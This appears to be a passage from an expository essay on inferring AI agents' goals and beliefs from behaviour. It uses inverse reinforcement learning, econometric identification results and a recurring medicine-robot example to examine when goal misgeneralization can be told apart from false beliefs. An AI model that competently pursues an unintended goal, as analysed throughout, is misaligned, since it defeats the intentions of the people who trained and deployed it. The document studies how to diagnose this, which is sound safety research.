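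Economists need to know people's actual preferences to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past sales are weak evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. Researchers therefore inferred car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. An investigator who wants to predict what a robot will do off-distribution needs to know its actual preferences for much the same reason.

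### Counting the unknowns

In the model that both fields use, an agent in state s values action a at:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r is the reward for taking the action now, and p is the probability the agent assigns to each next state s′. V is what the agent expects to gain from that state onwards. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. The agent follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q).

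Behaviour is therefore a function of three things, π = f(β, r, p), and Rawat and Rust ask whether an observer can run this function backwards. Comparing how often the agent takes two actions gives:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

So behaviour reveals only differences in Q, and each difference mixes present rewards, patience and beliefs about what will happen next.

With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, each of which gives one equation, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, for the discount factor, the rewards and the believed probabilities. With two states and two actions, that makes 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 unknowns and only 2 equations. This count is slightly high because the eight probabilities come in pairs that add up to 1, but seven unknowns remain after removing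 the redundant ones. With ten states and two actions, the formula gives 211 unknowns and 10 equations. Because the unknowns always outnumber the equations, many combinations of goal, patience and belief produce exactly the same behaviour.

### What it costs to close the gap

Economists most often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's believed probabilities match the real ones. An investigator can then estimate these probabilities by recording what follows each action. In the small example, this removes eight of the eleven unknowns. Economists often assume a value for the discount factor too, which leaves two unknown rewards and two equations.

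If the agent's beliefs are false, assuming they are correct will make its mistakes look like unusual preferences. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists model competing firms, describes a study that found strong evidence of biased beliefs at the fast-food chain Burger King. When the researchers assumed that the company's beliefs were unbiased, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition. Similarly, an investigator who assumes that the medicine robot knows where the medicine is will conclude from its trip to the wrong cupboard that it has the wrong goal.

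Strictly, rational expectations only require beliefs to be correct given the agent's information. A robot that has had no sign of the move could rationally expect to find the medicine on the right. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that economists must therefore also assume they know what information people have. Some newer algorithms avoid estimating the probabilities and learn directly from records of what followed each action. Rawat and Rust note that these algorithms still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened as what the agent expected.

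An investigator can also assume the reward is known and infer the beliefs. This is reasonable for a professional tennis player, who presumably wants to win. But any error in the assumed reward will then look like a false belief. Developers who want to find out a trained robot's goal can't use this approach, because it assumes the goal is already known.

A weaker assumption is that the investigator knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. Researchers studying readers of serialized fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story had zero reward and no later consequences. If the discount factor and the believed probabilities are also known, the anchor determines all the other rewards. For the robot, the investigator might assume that standing still has zero reward. But if the robot actually likes standing still, the model will fit its behaviour perfectly and still get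 its rewards wrong, as Rawat and Rust warn.

Patience is also hard to infer, because choices alone do not reveal the discount factor. A robot that ignores tomorrow's medicine may not want it, or may care little about tomorrow. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) therefore looks for changes that affect people's future payoffs but not their present ones.

These assumptions can work well. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to a control group and then accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. Such results support the assumptions taken together in that setting, but don't show that each one is true.

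### Rewards that fit equally well

Without an assumption about rewards, an investigator can always find one that fits perfectly by taking the logarithm of the policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With this reward, the agent expects zero future value in every state, so it considers only the present action. Its choice probabilities are proportional to exp(log π), which equals π. The agent wants to do exactly what it does, as in the "greedy" explanation from the no-free-lunch theorems.

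The medicine robot shows how much this can matter. Suppose it makes a single trip. Let x be how much more it values going right than going left for its own sake, and let y be how much more it values ending up with medicine than without. While the medicine is on the right and the robot knows it:

log (chance of going right / chance of going left) = x + y

If the robot goes right 90% of the time, x + y is log 9, or about 2.2. Any pair of numbers with that sum fits equally well. But if someone moves the medicine and the robot knows about it, the sum becomes x − y, and the predictions differ:

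| Value of going right, x | Value of having medicine, y | Goes right before the move | Goes right after the move, if it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The last row is the logarithm of the policy. The rows differ by what computer scientists call reward shaping. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to:

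r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

The agent now gets a bonus when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over many steps these cancel out, so its choices stay the same. But the formula averages the bonus using the old probabilities p, so if the agent's actions start leading to different states, the bonuses and losses no longer cancel.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer who knows the agent's policy, its discount factor and the real transition probabilities can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and that policy. In a grid of 100 squares, for example, the observer can choose 100 numbers freely.

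Rawat and Rust describe a case with a four-legged robot. One algorithm learned a reward that was tied to how the robot's body worked in training, and the robot failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs. With another algorithm, which learned the shaping terms separately and removed them from the reward, the robot found a new way to crawl. But this second algorithm is guaranteed to find the true reward only when each action has a single, predictable result and the reward doesn't depend on the action taken.

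### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Moving the medicine gives the investigator a second equation to combine with x + y = 2.2. If the robot goes right 10% of the time after the move, then x − y = −2.2, so x = 0 and y = 2.2, which means it wants the medicine. If it still goes right 90% of the time, then x − y = 2.2, so x = 2.2 and y = 0, which means it wants to go right.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for an agent that has the same reward function in two environments, which differ in what its actions lead to or in how much it discounts the future. If the environments differ enough, the agent's two policies determine the reward function except for an added constant, which never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping.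 The environments differ enough if the only shaping consistent with the behaviour in both is one that adds a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues add that when the condition is barely met, small errors in measuring the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter choose the environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which it passes on the way. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, it likes y too, and the distances indicate how much.

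An experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere can provably measure the agent's whole reward function as precisely as desired, apart from its zero and unit. The experimenter first has the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another. Repeating this for many pairs identifies the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the state's value, much as in Ramsey's procedure. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

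Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could only build walls and the best square was worth 10. With a single maze, even in the best of many attempts, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

### When the agent may have false beliefs

Both results assume that the agent behaves optimally in each environment, so it must know the consequences of its actions there. Neither result holds without that assumption.

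Suppose Amin and Singh's experimenter tests a robot with two buttons. Button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it, but the robot believes the reverse. In the place it prefers, it presses button 2 because it wants to stay, and the experimenter concludes that it would rather be elsewhere. In the other place, it presses button 1 because it wants to leave, and the experimenter concludes that it likes being there. These conclusions agree, so nothing seems wrong. If the robot also mixes up the buttons for the gambles, every state with a true value of R on a scale from 0 to 1 gets a measured value of 1 − R. The experimenter's reward function is then precise and consistent but exactly backwards. The robot would soon discover its mistake if it learned from its presses, but otherwise it could pass every check.

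Cao and colleagues' theorem gives an equally misleading answer if the agent doesn't notice that its environment has changed, because its policy is then the same in both environments. When the policies are identical, the theorem's equations have only one solution, in which the agent values all states equally and its reward is the logarithm of its policy plus a constant. So if the medicine robot wants the medicine but hasn't noticed the move, an investigator will get the unique answer that the robot wants to go right.

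The cupboard example shows what has gone wrong. Let q be the robot's credence that the medicine is on the right. The equation for any trip is then:

log (chance of going right / chance of going left) = x + (2q − 1) × y

If q is still 1 after the move, the second equation is identical to the first, so it adds no information about the goal. Observing more environments doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each one adds an equation but may also add another unknown credence.

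The investigator can make progress by observing the robot when its beliefs are known. Suppose it goes right 90% of the time when it sees the medicine on the right, and 10% of the time when it sees the medicine on the left. If it believes what it sees, then x = 0 and y = 2.2. If it later goes right 90% of the time in a dark room with the medicine on the left, its credence that the medicine is on the right must be close to 1, and the false-belief reading is correct. This conclusion assumes that the robot's goal is the same in the dark as in the light.

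Economists have proved similar results for competing firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes one that determines a firm's payoffs and remaining beliefs from reliable estimates of its beliefs at two values of some variable. The result also requires an exclusion restriction, an assumption that the variable affects only certain parts of the model. The survey also covers work by An, Hu and Xiao that identifies people's beliefs without assuming that all those beliefs are true. When there is no final period, however, their method requires people to have rational expectations about at least one variable.

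*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who decide how much attention to pay before they choose. It shows that an economist who knows the rest of the model can in principle recover people's initial beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. But an economist who doesn't know the beliefs in advance can infer only some features of one part of the utility function from the choices. As in the dark room, an investigator needs to know something about either the goal or the beliefs to infer the other.

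### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of an agent is perfect, and Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error in the model often leads to a large error in the inferred goal. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they are opposites. An assumed model is robust to some error if the inferred reward is always within a chosen distance of the true one.

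An investigator who uses the Boltzmann rule but misjudges how random the agent's choices are will still rank all policies correctly. Errors about what the agent expects its actions to do are much more serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the assumed outcome probabilities differ at all from the ones the agent uses, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than a distance of 0.5 to the true one. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. Any error in the assumed discount factor has the same effect.

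In extreme cases, a small error in the assumed credence can lead an investigator to infer the wrong preference. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 1,000 to finding medicine in the cupboard on the right, −1,000 to finding that cupboard empty, and 1 to going left whatever happens. Its credence that the medicine is on the right is 0.51. Going right is then worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20, so the robot usually goes right. An investigator who assumes a credence of 0.50 will infer that the robot prefers going right at even odds. But at even odds going right would be worth 0, so the robot would prefer going left, which is worth 1.

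With stakes of 10 and −10, the same difference in credence would not have changed which option the robot preferred. The theorems concern the worst case over all possible reward functions, and a typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, but they note that the proof relies on agents that hardly care about anything. They suggest that excluding such agents might give better guarantees. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a more accurate model of the agent reduced the error in the inferred reward.

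### Asking about beliefs

Manski concluded that economists should stop relying on choices alone and ask people what they expect. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share some money with a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski calculated the best offers for six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how likely they think the responder is to accept. With $100 to share, they would offer:

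| Believed chance of acceptance | Wants only their own money | Cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer half, including two that care only about their own money. For example, a selfish proposer in the bottom row expects $25 from an even split (0.5 × $50) and $24 from offering $40 (0.4 × $60).

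An observer who assumes the wrong beliefs can also miss a goal entirely. Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much education will pay, an economist who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about pay at all. He thought it implausible that their expectations were even roughly correct, because labour economists themselves disagree about the returns to education. Nobody can observe what graduates would have earned if they had left school earlier.

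Many economists distrusted survey questions about people's expectations and thought one should believe only what people do, not what they say. Manski found little evidence for this as a general rule. Surveys since the early 1990s have shown that people are as willing to give probabilities as to answer ordinary questions about their attitudes. They use the whole range from 0 to 100%, usually rounding to the nearest 5%. Earlier, F. Thomas Juster had found that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers about their intentions.

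A reported probability still has to reflect what the person or robot believes. If a robot's report does, the investigator can put the reported probabilities directly into the equation for its trips.

Precise reports matter most when the robot's credence has barely changed. Suppose a robot that wants only the medicine has a credence of 1 before the move and 0.95 after it. If the investigator measures the second credence as 0.90, the equations give x = 1.1 and y = 1.1, which wrongly suggests that the robot cares about the cupboard as much as the medicine. If the robot instead saw the move and its credence fell to 0, measuring that credence as 0.05 gives x = −0.1 and y = 2.3, which is very close to the truth.

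## Theorems about agents in new conditions

A mathematical definition of goal misgeneralization must specify what counts as competently pursuing the wrong goal, and that depends on what the agent knows. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone swapped the labels may be competent and want the patient to recover. The definition therefore needs some assumption about the agent's beliefs, even if that assumption is implicit.

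### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can explain a system by how it works or by what it believes and wants. For example, a full description of how a Go-playing neural network works is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation.

They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. Its probability under each description is:

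p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here R is a possible goal, d is a possible device, and η is the probability of each before anyone observes the system. Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy undergoes it if the policy earns little reward in the new conditions and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

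They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths built by rule instead of training an agent. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Type of path | How they constructed it | Agent score | Device score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
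| As in training | shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | shortest path to the usual square, though the goal is elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | random steps, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classified all four correctly. But an agent that wanted to reach the goal and believed the goal was still on the usual square would take the same path as in the second row. The check shows that the method can tell purposeful from aimless movement, but it does not test whether the method can tell a wrong goal from a false belief when an agent moves purposefully towards the wrong square.

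The method can't make that distinction because it assumes that the agent's beliefs are true. It considers every accessible square as a possible goal. To score each square, it finds the best moves for reaching it in the actual grid and assumes that an agent with that goal would make them, with occasional random errors.

Langosco and colleagues also mention a popular alternative that makes trajectories more probable the more reward they earn:

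p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Suppose someone has moved the medicine to the left-hand cupboard and the medicine robot goes right. Let success have value k, whichever goal the robot has. Going right has value k if the robot wants the right-hand cupboard and zero if it wants the medicine, so the formula makes the trip e^k times as probable under the cupboard goal. This ratio is about 2.7 if k is 1 and about 22,000 if k is 10. It is the same whether or not the robot knew about the move, so an investigator could report overwhelming evidence of a wrong goal when the robot just didn't know the medicine had been moved.

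They also mention training agents on each reward function and observing how the agents behave, though they say the calculation would be intractable. This would at least account for mistakes that agents pick up in training. But if the agents were trained in the original conditions, where both goals earn the same reward, each reward function would produce the same mix of agents, so the comparison could not favour either goal.

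### Adding a term for belief

An investigator could extend the calculation to average over beliefs as well as goals, much as reward inference has to average over planners. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows this, since an agent can have an imperfect model of its environment and learn from experience, but their grid experiment doesn't use that flexibility.

The path to the usual square would then be equally probable under the wrong-goal and false-belief readings, so observing it would favour neither.

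The investigator would also have to limit which beliefs to consider. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and goal, and generally for many. If an agent could believe in any environment, every device with a deterministic policy would count as a perfectly rational agent. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can separate agents from devices.

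Requiring the agent to update its beliefs does not solve this. McGregor and colleagues show that a policy optimal at one step is still optimal at the next, for a suitably updated environment. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), notes that this updating differs from ordinary Bayesian learning because the agent has to reason at every step as if it had not yet succeeded.

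Langosco and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only true beliefs. As a result, their definition can classify two agents differently even though both have the intended goal and a false belief. An agent that is wrong about where the goal is will walk efficiently to the wrong square and count as a case of goal misgeneralization. An agent that is wrong about where the walls are may take detours that are not the shortest path to anywhere. Each needless step makes the agent description less probable, so an agent that takes enough of them will count as a capability failure.

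*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. These agents sometimes favour a target because they wrongly believe they can reach it. The paper argues that reducing these false beliefs reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization.

### When the agent can observe the change

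*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem by comparing environments. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A maze is "distinguishing" if a mouse could do as well as possible at reaching the corner and still do badly at reaching the cheese. Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when such mazes are rare in training but common afterwards.

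Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, always heading for the corner lowers the average by at most 0.01, so training may stop at that policy. Suppose also that 90% of later mazes are distinguishing, and that going to the corner in one of them can lower the reward by more than 0.5. By the first theorem, the policy can then fall more than 0.45 short of the best possible average.

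Their second theorem concerns a different kind of training, in which an opponent keeps choosing the mazes where the policy has the greatest regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner will keep meeting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If training brings the worst-case regret within a small margin of its minimum, the policy will be within that margin of the best possible reward in any later mix of the same mazes.

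Both theorems assume that the policy receives a full description of the maze, including where the cheese is. A failure therefore can't be due to missing information, but the mouse may still misread what it receives. The theorems describe a policy only by its actions, so they don't distinguish a mouse that fails to recognize cheese from one that doesn't want it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider agents that see only part of their environment. Such agents may sometimes fail even with the best policy. If the medicine robot can't see inside the cupboards and has time for only one trip, an opponent can always put the medicine where the robot is less likely to go. The robot can do no better than choose at random and fail half the time. In their guarantee for such agents, only failures beyond this unavoidable loss count against the policy.

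### Competence in every new condition

A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. Friedl and colleagues use one such model for the true environment and another, the agent's subjective model, for the agent's beliefs about it. They assume the agent correctly perceives whatever it observes, so its mistakes can come only from what it infers.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. They correctly report that a player was onside, but he ignores them and calls offside. He wants to make the right call, but his subjective model is false, so Friedl and colleagues count this as a failure of capability. They contrast him with a referee whose honest linesmen are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake, this referee believes something false even though his model is accurate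 and nobody in his position could have done better.

In their framework, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every condition that might arise. It is "robustly capable" for some utility function if all these policies are optimal. Suppose developers train an agent for a utility function U in one set of conditions. It goal-misgeneralizes in a set of new conditions if:

1. In every training condition, its policy is optimal for U.
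2. In every new condition, its policy is optimal for some other utility function Ũ and very bad for U.

They then prove that training can lead to this. Suppose U and Ũ have the same optimal policies throughout training but differ sharply in some new condition. An agent that wants Ũ, understands the world correctly and always acts optimally will, judged by U, act perfectly in training and do very badly in the new condition. A training method that might produce any agent with a perfect training record might therefore produce this one. The proof does not establish how likely that is.

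A similar argument works for false beliefs. An agent could have the intended goal and a subjective model that is correct about everything that matters in training but wrong about the new condition. This agent would also have a perfect training record, so the same training method might produce it.

The second part of the definition is meant to exclude mere incompetence, but it also has implications for the agent's beliefs because of a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem applies to an agent that acts optimally after every change in a large class, which includes fixing a variable, shifting its value, hiding it from the agent, and random mixtures of these. In almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, an observer can use the agent's policies to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects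 the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose the robot values the medicine equally wherever it is, and let p be its credence that the medicine is on the right on an ordinary day. The investigator announces that with probability λ someone will put the medicine on the left, and that otherwise this is an ordinary day. The robot should go right as long as:

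(1 − λ) × p > 0.5

If the robot switches to the left when λ reaches 0.375, its credence is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If the robot acts optimally in all these cases, 0.8 must also be the true probability. With any other credence, it would switch too early or too late and lose reward for some values of λ.

By the same reasoning, an agent that acts optimally for Ũ in a wide enough range of new conditions must understand whatever is relevant to Ũ. Friedl and colleagues say that robust capability "all but guarantees" a correct subjective model, given the assumptions of Richens and Everitt. An agent that is generally confused about its surroundings would soon do something that serves no single goal.

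### What competence leaves open

For this result, Richens and Everitt assume that the observer already knows the agent's utility function, as Friedl and colleagues also point out. Suppose the robot values a dose from the right-hand cupboard four times as much as one from the left. It should then switch when 4 × (1 − λ) × p equals 1 − (1 − λ) × p. The same switch at λ = 0.375 implies a credence of 0.32 instead of 0.8.

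An agent's competence at a goal is also evidence only about beliefs relevant to that goal. Suppose the household blocks corridors and moves the right-hand cupboard around the house, and the robot always takes the best route to it. If the robot wants to reach the cupboard, it must understand corridors and know where the cupboard is, but it may have no idea where the medicine is.

A robot that wanted the medicine, and believed it was in that cupboard no matter what it observed, would take the same routes. It would satisfy the second part of the definition, with reaching the cupboard as Ũ, provided that the medicine was elsewhere in every new condition. Requiring competence therefore rules out many false beliefs, but not those that make the agent act exactly as if it had another goal.

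The theorem also assumes that the best policy changes when the environment does, so it doesn't apply to a goal such as "turn right", which the same action always achieves. It further assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility directly, without first changing the environment. This excludes a robot whose movements change where it is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, and Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension from 2025.

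Finally, the agent must know what has changed. In the version of the theorem restated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), someone tells the agent which change applies. The result also covers an agent that adapts without being told, but the medicine robot hasn't been told about the move and hasn't adapted to it.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests a version of its theorem that could reveal false beliefs. The observer assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real world, and can then recover something like that subjective model. But the theorem is for agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, so an investigator who used it on the robot would have to assume that the robot had adopted its assigned goal.

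A single failure provides far less information than any of these results require. Suppose there are ten new conditions, and in each one the robot either always goes left or always goes right. That allows 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and one trip rules out only half of them. The investigator still can't tell whether the robot acts optimally for one particular unintended goal in all ten conditions.

The investigator could instead apply the definition to the one condition observed. A robot that always goes right in that condition easily meets the definition, because its policy is optimal for reaching the right-hand cupboard and very bad for fetching the medicine. But a robot that wanted the medicine and had no sign that it had been moved would also meet the definition. With only one new condition, we can no longer infer from a robot's competence whether its beliefs are true.

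### Predicting an agent whose training beliefs are true

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an investigator can conclude from assumptions about both an agent's goal and its beliefs. It assumes that the agent maximizes a known utility according to its own causal model, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about what each decision leads to in the training environment are true. The second assumption is plausible if the agent had plenty of experience in that environment.

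The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%. The AI knows these rates and how they vary with blood pressure, which has two levels. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one of these levels.

Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that agree about everything in the training data but disagree about these patients:

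| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 40% | 80% |

Suppose the first model is true and the AI has learned the second. It will switch to B, expecting to help 80% of patients, but will help only 20%. An investigator would see an AI that did well in training and then consistently chose the worse treatment. Yet the AI has the intended goal, and all its beliefs about the training environment are true.

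Bellot and colleagues measure how open the AI's choice remains using the "preference gap" between two decisions, A and B. The gap is the expected utility of A minus that of B, according to the AI's own model, and ranges from −1 to 1. The investigator can't observe the gap, but can calculate its lowest possible value under the assumptions. If that value is above 0, the AI must prefer A, so the investigator can rule out B. Bellot and colleagues call an AI "weakly predictable" if the investigator can rule out at least one decision in this way.

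In training, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. A helped all of them, and B helped half. The other 60% never had that blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about how they will respond once they have it. In the worst case for A, it believes that A would help none of them and B would help all of them. It then expects A to help 40% of all patients and B to help 20% + 60% = 80%, so A's rate minus B's is −0.4. In the worst case for B, it believes the reverse and expects B to help 20% and A to help 40% + 60% = 100%, so B's rate minus A's is −0.8.

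Their first theorem gives the general rule. In this simple case, let q be the share of training patients who had that blood pressure, and let h_A and h_B be the shares who had it and recovered under each treatment. Then:

lowest gap for A over B = h_A − (h_B + 1 − q)

The theorem also shows that nobody could do better with the same information. If no pair of decisions has a lowest gap above 0, each decision looks best under some model that fits the data.

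More relevant experience can change this. If 80% of training patients had that blood pressure, and A still helped all of them and B helped half of them, the gap would be at least 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the investigator could be sure that the AI would not choose B.

The AI must also know what has changed. The third theorem considers an agent that learns only that something about a variable is different, not what. No amount of training data then rules out any decision, and the lowest gap is always −1. A little information about the change can raise the lowest gap. If the AI learns that 90% of patients in a new population have that blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, the lowest gap for A among those patients rises to −0.55, though the one for B stays at −1.

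### How much each assumption contributes

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about belief and about the goal, using the original example with the second drug:

| Beliefs about training | Goal | Lowest gap for A over B | Lowest gap for B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | the intended one | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| slightly wrong | the intended one | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| true | a closely related proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
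| true | unconstrained | −1 | −1 |

Every number is negative, so even under the strongest assumptions the investigator cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. A gap of −0.4 means that the AI could prefer B by 0.4 without contradicting anything the investigator has assumed or observed, not that it actually does. Without any data, the investigator would have to allow a gap of −1.

In the second row, the AI's probabilities for the training environment may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total. Bellot and colleagues estimated these two gaps by randomly sampling probabilities within this limit, so the true minimums may be lower. Shifting 0.1 of the probability in the least favourable way for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9.

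In the third row, the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the biological marker that its developers use. When the marker indicates health, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lowest gap for A is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Raising the agreement to 100% would improve this only to −0.6, because nothing is assumed about patients whose marker indicates illness, and the AI might count some of them as healthy.

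The last row of the table shows that true beliefs about training do not help in predicting an agent whose goal could be anything. The table does not show that uncertainty about goals matters more than uncertainty about beliefs, because the sizes of the two errors are arbitrary. A larger error in the AI's beliefs would lower the second row further.

### What a verdict of "wrong goal" amounts to

An investigator can also reason backward from the AI's choice to the assumptions behind these bounds. In the version where 80% of training patients had the relevant blood pressure, the lowest gap for A was 0.2. If the AI gives B anyway, at least one assumption must be false. It could be the assumption that the AI has the intended goal, that its beliefs about training are correct, that it knows about the second drug, or that it chooses the treatment it thinks best. To blame the goal, the investigator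 must defend the other assumptions.

Stated exactly, a verdict of "wrong goal" has this form. Let U be the intended utility function, B a set of possible beliefs and λ the largest loss that the agent might accept through carelessness or limited reasoning. If:

1. the agent's beliefs when it acted were in B,
2. the agent chose an option within λ of the best, by its own goal and beliefs, and
3. under every set of beliefs in B, some other available option was better by more than λ, according to U,

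then the agent's goal when it acted was not U. If it had been, the second and third conditions would contradict each other.

For the medicine robot, let success be worth 1 and let p be its credence that the medicine is on the right. If it wants the medicine, going left is better than going right by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If λ is 0.1 and p was below 0.45, a trip to the right shows that the robot does not have the intended goal. If the investigator knows only that p was somewhere between 0 and 0.9, the third condition fails and the investigator can't draw a conclusion from the trip.

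The verdict therefore depends heavily on the choice of B, the set of beliefs the agent might hold. Langosco and colleagues' calculation in effect includes only the true beliefs, which makes it easy to conclude that the agent has the wrong goal. Grounding allows every model that fits the training environment, and there are often too many of these to support a verdict. An investigator who wants to use a narrower set needs evidence about what this particular agent believed when it acted.

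Even a sound verdict only rules out the intended goal. Under that goal, a dose from either cupboard is equally good, so the verdict would also be correct for a robot that wanted the medicine but strongly preferred doses from the right. That robot would go left once it was sure the medicine was there. To conclude that the robot only wants to reach the right-hand cupboard, the investigator would have to know its beliefs and observe it in a case where the two goals would lead to different actions.

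## Experiments in which the true goal or belief is known

Researchers can test methods for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs on cases where they already know part of the answer. They may have programmed the agent's goal and beliefs themselves, or given human players a task with an obvious goal. Where no true answer exists, some researchers compare a model's inferences with people's judgements.

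### Inferring beliefs and desires from a path

A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

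People who watch an animation of this walk usually conclude that the student likes the Mexican truck best and wrongly thought it was behind the building, although that truck never appears. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a computer model that reaches the same conclusion. The model starts by giving roughly equal probability to a wide range of desires and initial credences. It then calculates how a nearly rational student with each combination would walk, and raises the probability of the combinations that make the actual path likely. It assumes that each step has a cost, that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, and that he updates his credences correctly.

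A simplified calculation shows what the path reveals. Suppose the student values the Korean truck at 40 and the Lebanese truck at 0. Looking behind the building costs him 10, and coming back costs another 10. If he values the Mexican truck at v and has credence m that it is there, then:

Value of looking = m × (v − 10) + (1 − m) × (40 − 20)

Stopping at the Korean truck is worth 40. He should look if m is above 0.67 when v is 60, above 0.40 when v is 80, and above 0.29 when v is 100. He turns back, which shows that he prefers the Korean truck to the Lebanese one, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican truck. But a strong desire with a low credence and a weaker desire with a high credence explain the detour equally well.

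Baker and colleagues noted that a man who walks to a locked library may have thought it was open, or may have needed a book badly enough to go even though he thought it was probably closed.

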